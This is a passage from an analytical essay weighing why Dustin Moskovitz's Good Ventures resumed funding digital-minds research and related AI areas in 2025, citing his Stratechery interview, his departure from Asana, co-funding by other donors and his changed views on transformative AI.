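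People were still blaming Moskovitz for the whole movement. On 10 October 2025, nine days after Berger's comment, he recorded a conversation with Ben Thompson, published as Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*. Thompson suggested that by giving effective altruists millions he was "sort of enabling the whole lot of them". Moskovitz answered that there was no single effective altruist organisation, and that he gave money to particular groups for particular work. He compared the charge to saying that someone was giving money to Antifa. In 2024 he had doubted that outsiders would accept such distinctions, so the reputational problem apparently remained, even if he had become readier to argue about it.

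The growth of model welfare work is well documented, but its effect on the donors is a guess. That growth also can't explain why Good Ventures became more open to right-of-centre AI policy at the same time, since a welfare section in a report on Claude doesn't make Republican advocacy less awkward for a Democratic donor.

A better-documented explanation is that Moskovitz had more time, having stepped down as Asana's chief executive earlier in 2025. He told Stratechery that the job had exhausted him, that his philanthropy had become larger and more complex, and that he found it harder to do both properly. He said he had been drawn into disagreements with Open Philanthropy's programme officers but "wouldn't have time to really pursue my version of the argument". He had made much the same complaint to Habryka in 2024.

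In the invented example of a donor with 100 hours of attention, another 15 hours would be enough to fund digital minds without cutting anything else. More free time could plausibly have had the same effect on Moskovitz. The timing fits. The pattern does too, because he left Asana partly to concentrate on AI and would have had no more reason than before to think about shrimp. But he gave that reason to explain his change of job, and never connected it with digital minds. More time could also have hurt the field if he had used it to argue with programme officers about grants he disliked.

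Other donors may have made the burden on Good Ventures easier to bear. Their share of the money that Open Philanthropy raised or directed rose from about 15% in 2024 to roughly a fifth in 2025, when they provided over $200 million. This left Good Ventures a little less exposed, though it still provided most of the money. Berger mentioned other donors in his comment, but as a reason the change would make little practical difference, not as its cause.

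Some of these donors were already funding digital minds work before the 2024 refusal. The NYU Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program, which studies both animals and AI systems, received a $6 million endowment in May 2024, with $5 million from The Navigation Fund and $1 million from Polaris Ventures. Their support was not enough to persuade Good Ventures to keep funding the field a month later. By mid-2025, however, several of these donors were jointly funding a public programme, with Longview choosing the grantees and taking responsibility for them.

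Berger's logarithmic model complicates this explanation, because it implies that a funder looking only at cost-effectiveness would have had a stronger reason to enter the field in 2024 than in 2025. The arrival of other donors could still attract a funder that had stayed out because it did not want to answer for the field alone, which is roughly the reason Moskovitz had given. However, Coefficient Giving also expected that working with other donors would tempt it to be more risk-averse, and Berger wanted to resist that temptation.

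The last possibility is that Moskovitz had come to believe more strongly in the research. He did not mention AI welfare in the interview, so there is no direct evidence for this. As an observer on Anthropic's board, he would have had good opportunities to hear about its welfare work, but this does not show that he was persuaded by it.

The interview is better evidence that he had become more convinced about AI in general. He recalled once dismissing the idea of an AI takeover as science fiction. Even around the time of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, he had thought such systems would never scale because they couldn't do mathematics. He later reviewed his predictions and found they had been wrong. He now expected transformative AI soon and considered its dangers a present problem.

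This kind of conviction would explain why all the reopened areas were close to AI. If very capable systems are only a few years away, there is less time to work out how to treat them and less reason to turn down a useful policy grant because of the grantee's politics. But Moskovitz already held some of these views in 2024, when his concern about AI safety was a reason to leave digital minds to others. The same concern could have led him to return only if he had also come to see the research as part of preparing for advanced AI rather than a distraction from it, and he has not said publicly that he did.
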